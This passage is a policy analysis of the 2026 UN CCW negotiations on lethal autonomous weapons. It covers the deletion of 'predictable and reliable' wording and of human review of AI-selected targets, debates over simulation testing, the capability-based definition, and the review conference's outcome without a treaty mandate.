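The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in that draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants wanted to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability that the group had previously agreed to. A later version evidently restored a requirement to operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner, because Yu reports that American and Russian diplomats had it deleted during the last 15 hours of talks in September. They also removed a requirement for human review before an attack on a target selected by AI.

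This account comes from anonymous sources, and neither government answered the Washington Post's questions. The United Nations transcript supports part of it. Austria's delegate regretted that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

Deleting "predictable" and "reliable" matters less for predictability than for reliability. "Predictable" would have applied to the operation of the weapon itself. If the final text still requires people to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, they can meet that requirement either by understanding the model or by limiting its use so tightly that its mistakes can do little harm. No comparable requirement replaces "reliable", and a weapon used within narrow limits can have foreseeable effects and still attack the wrong object half the time.

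The wording on testing also changed. In another United Nations transcript, Australia asks the group to put the word "realistic" back before "simulations". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, doubts that even realistic simulations would be enough, and argues that they can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. Determinism does not make a system's behaviour easy to predict, however, because an image classifier with fixed parameters is deterministic and its outputs on new images can still be unexpected. The coalition's point about complexity is better founded, because a simulation can test only the situations and appearances its developers built into it.

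The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. According to the group's chair, the final elements are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. They also require "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Turkey said it did not read the phrase as requiring constant direct control.

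The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair explained that it covers a weapon able to choose among objects within a class of targets, even if people defined the class. This is sensible for learned systems, since a software update can add such a capability to a drone without changing how it looks.

In October, a group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador then suggested a slower schedule, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

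The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers had prevented this. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single state can still block one in 2028.
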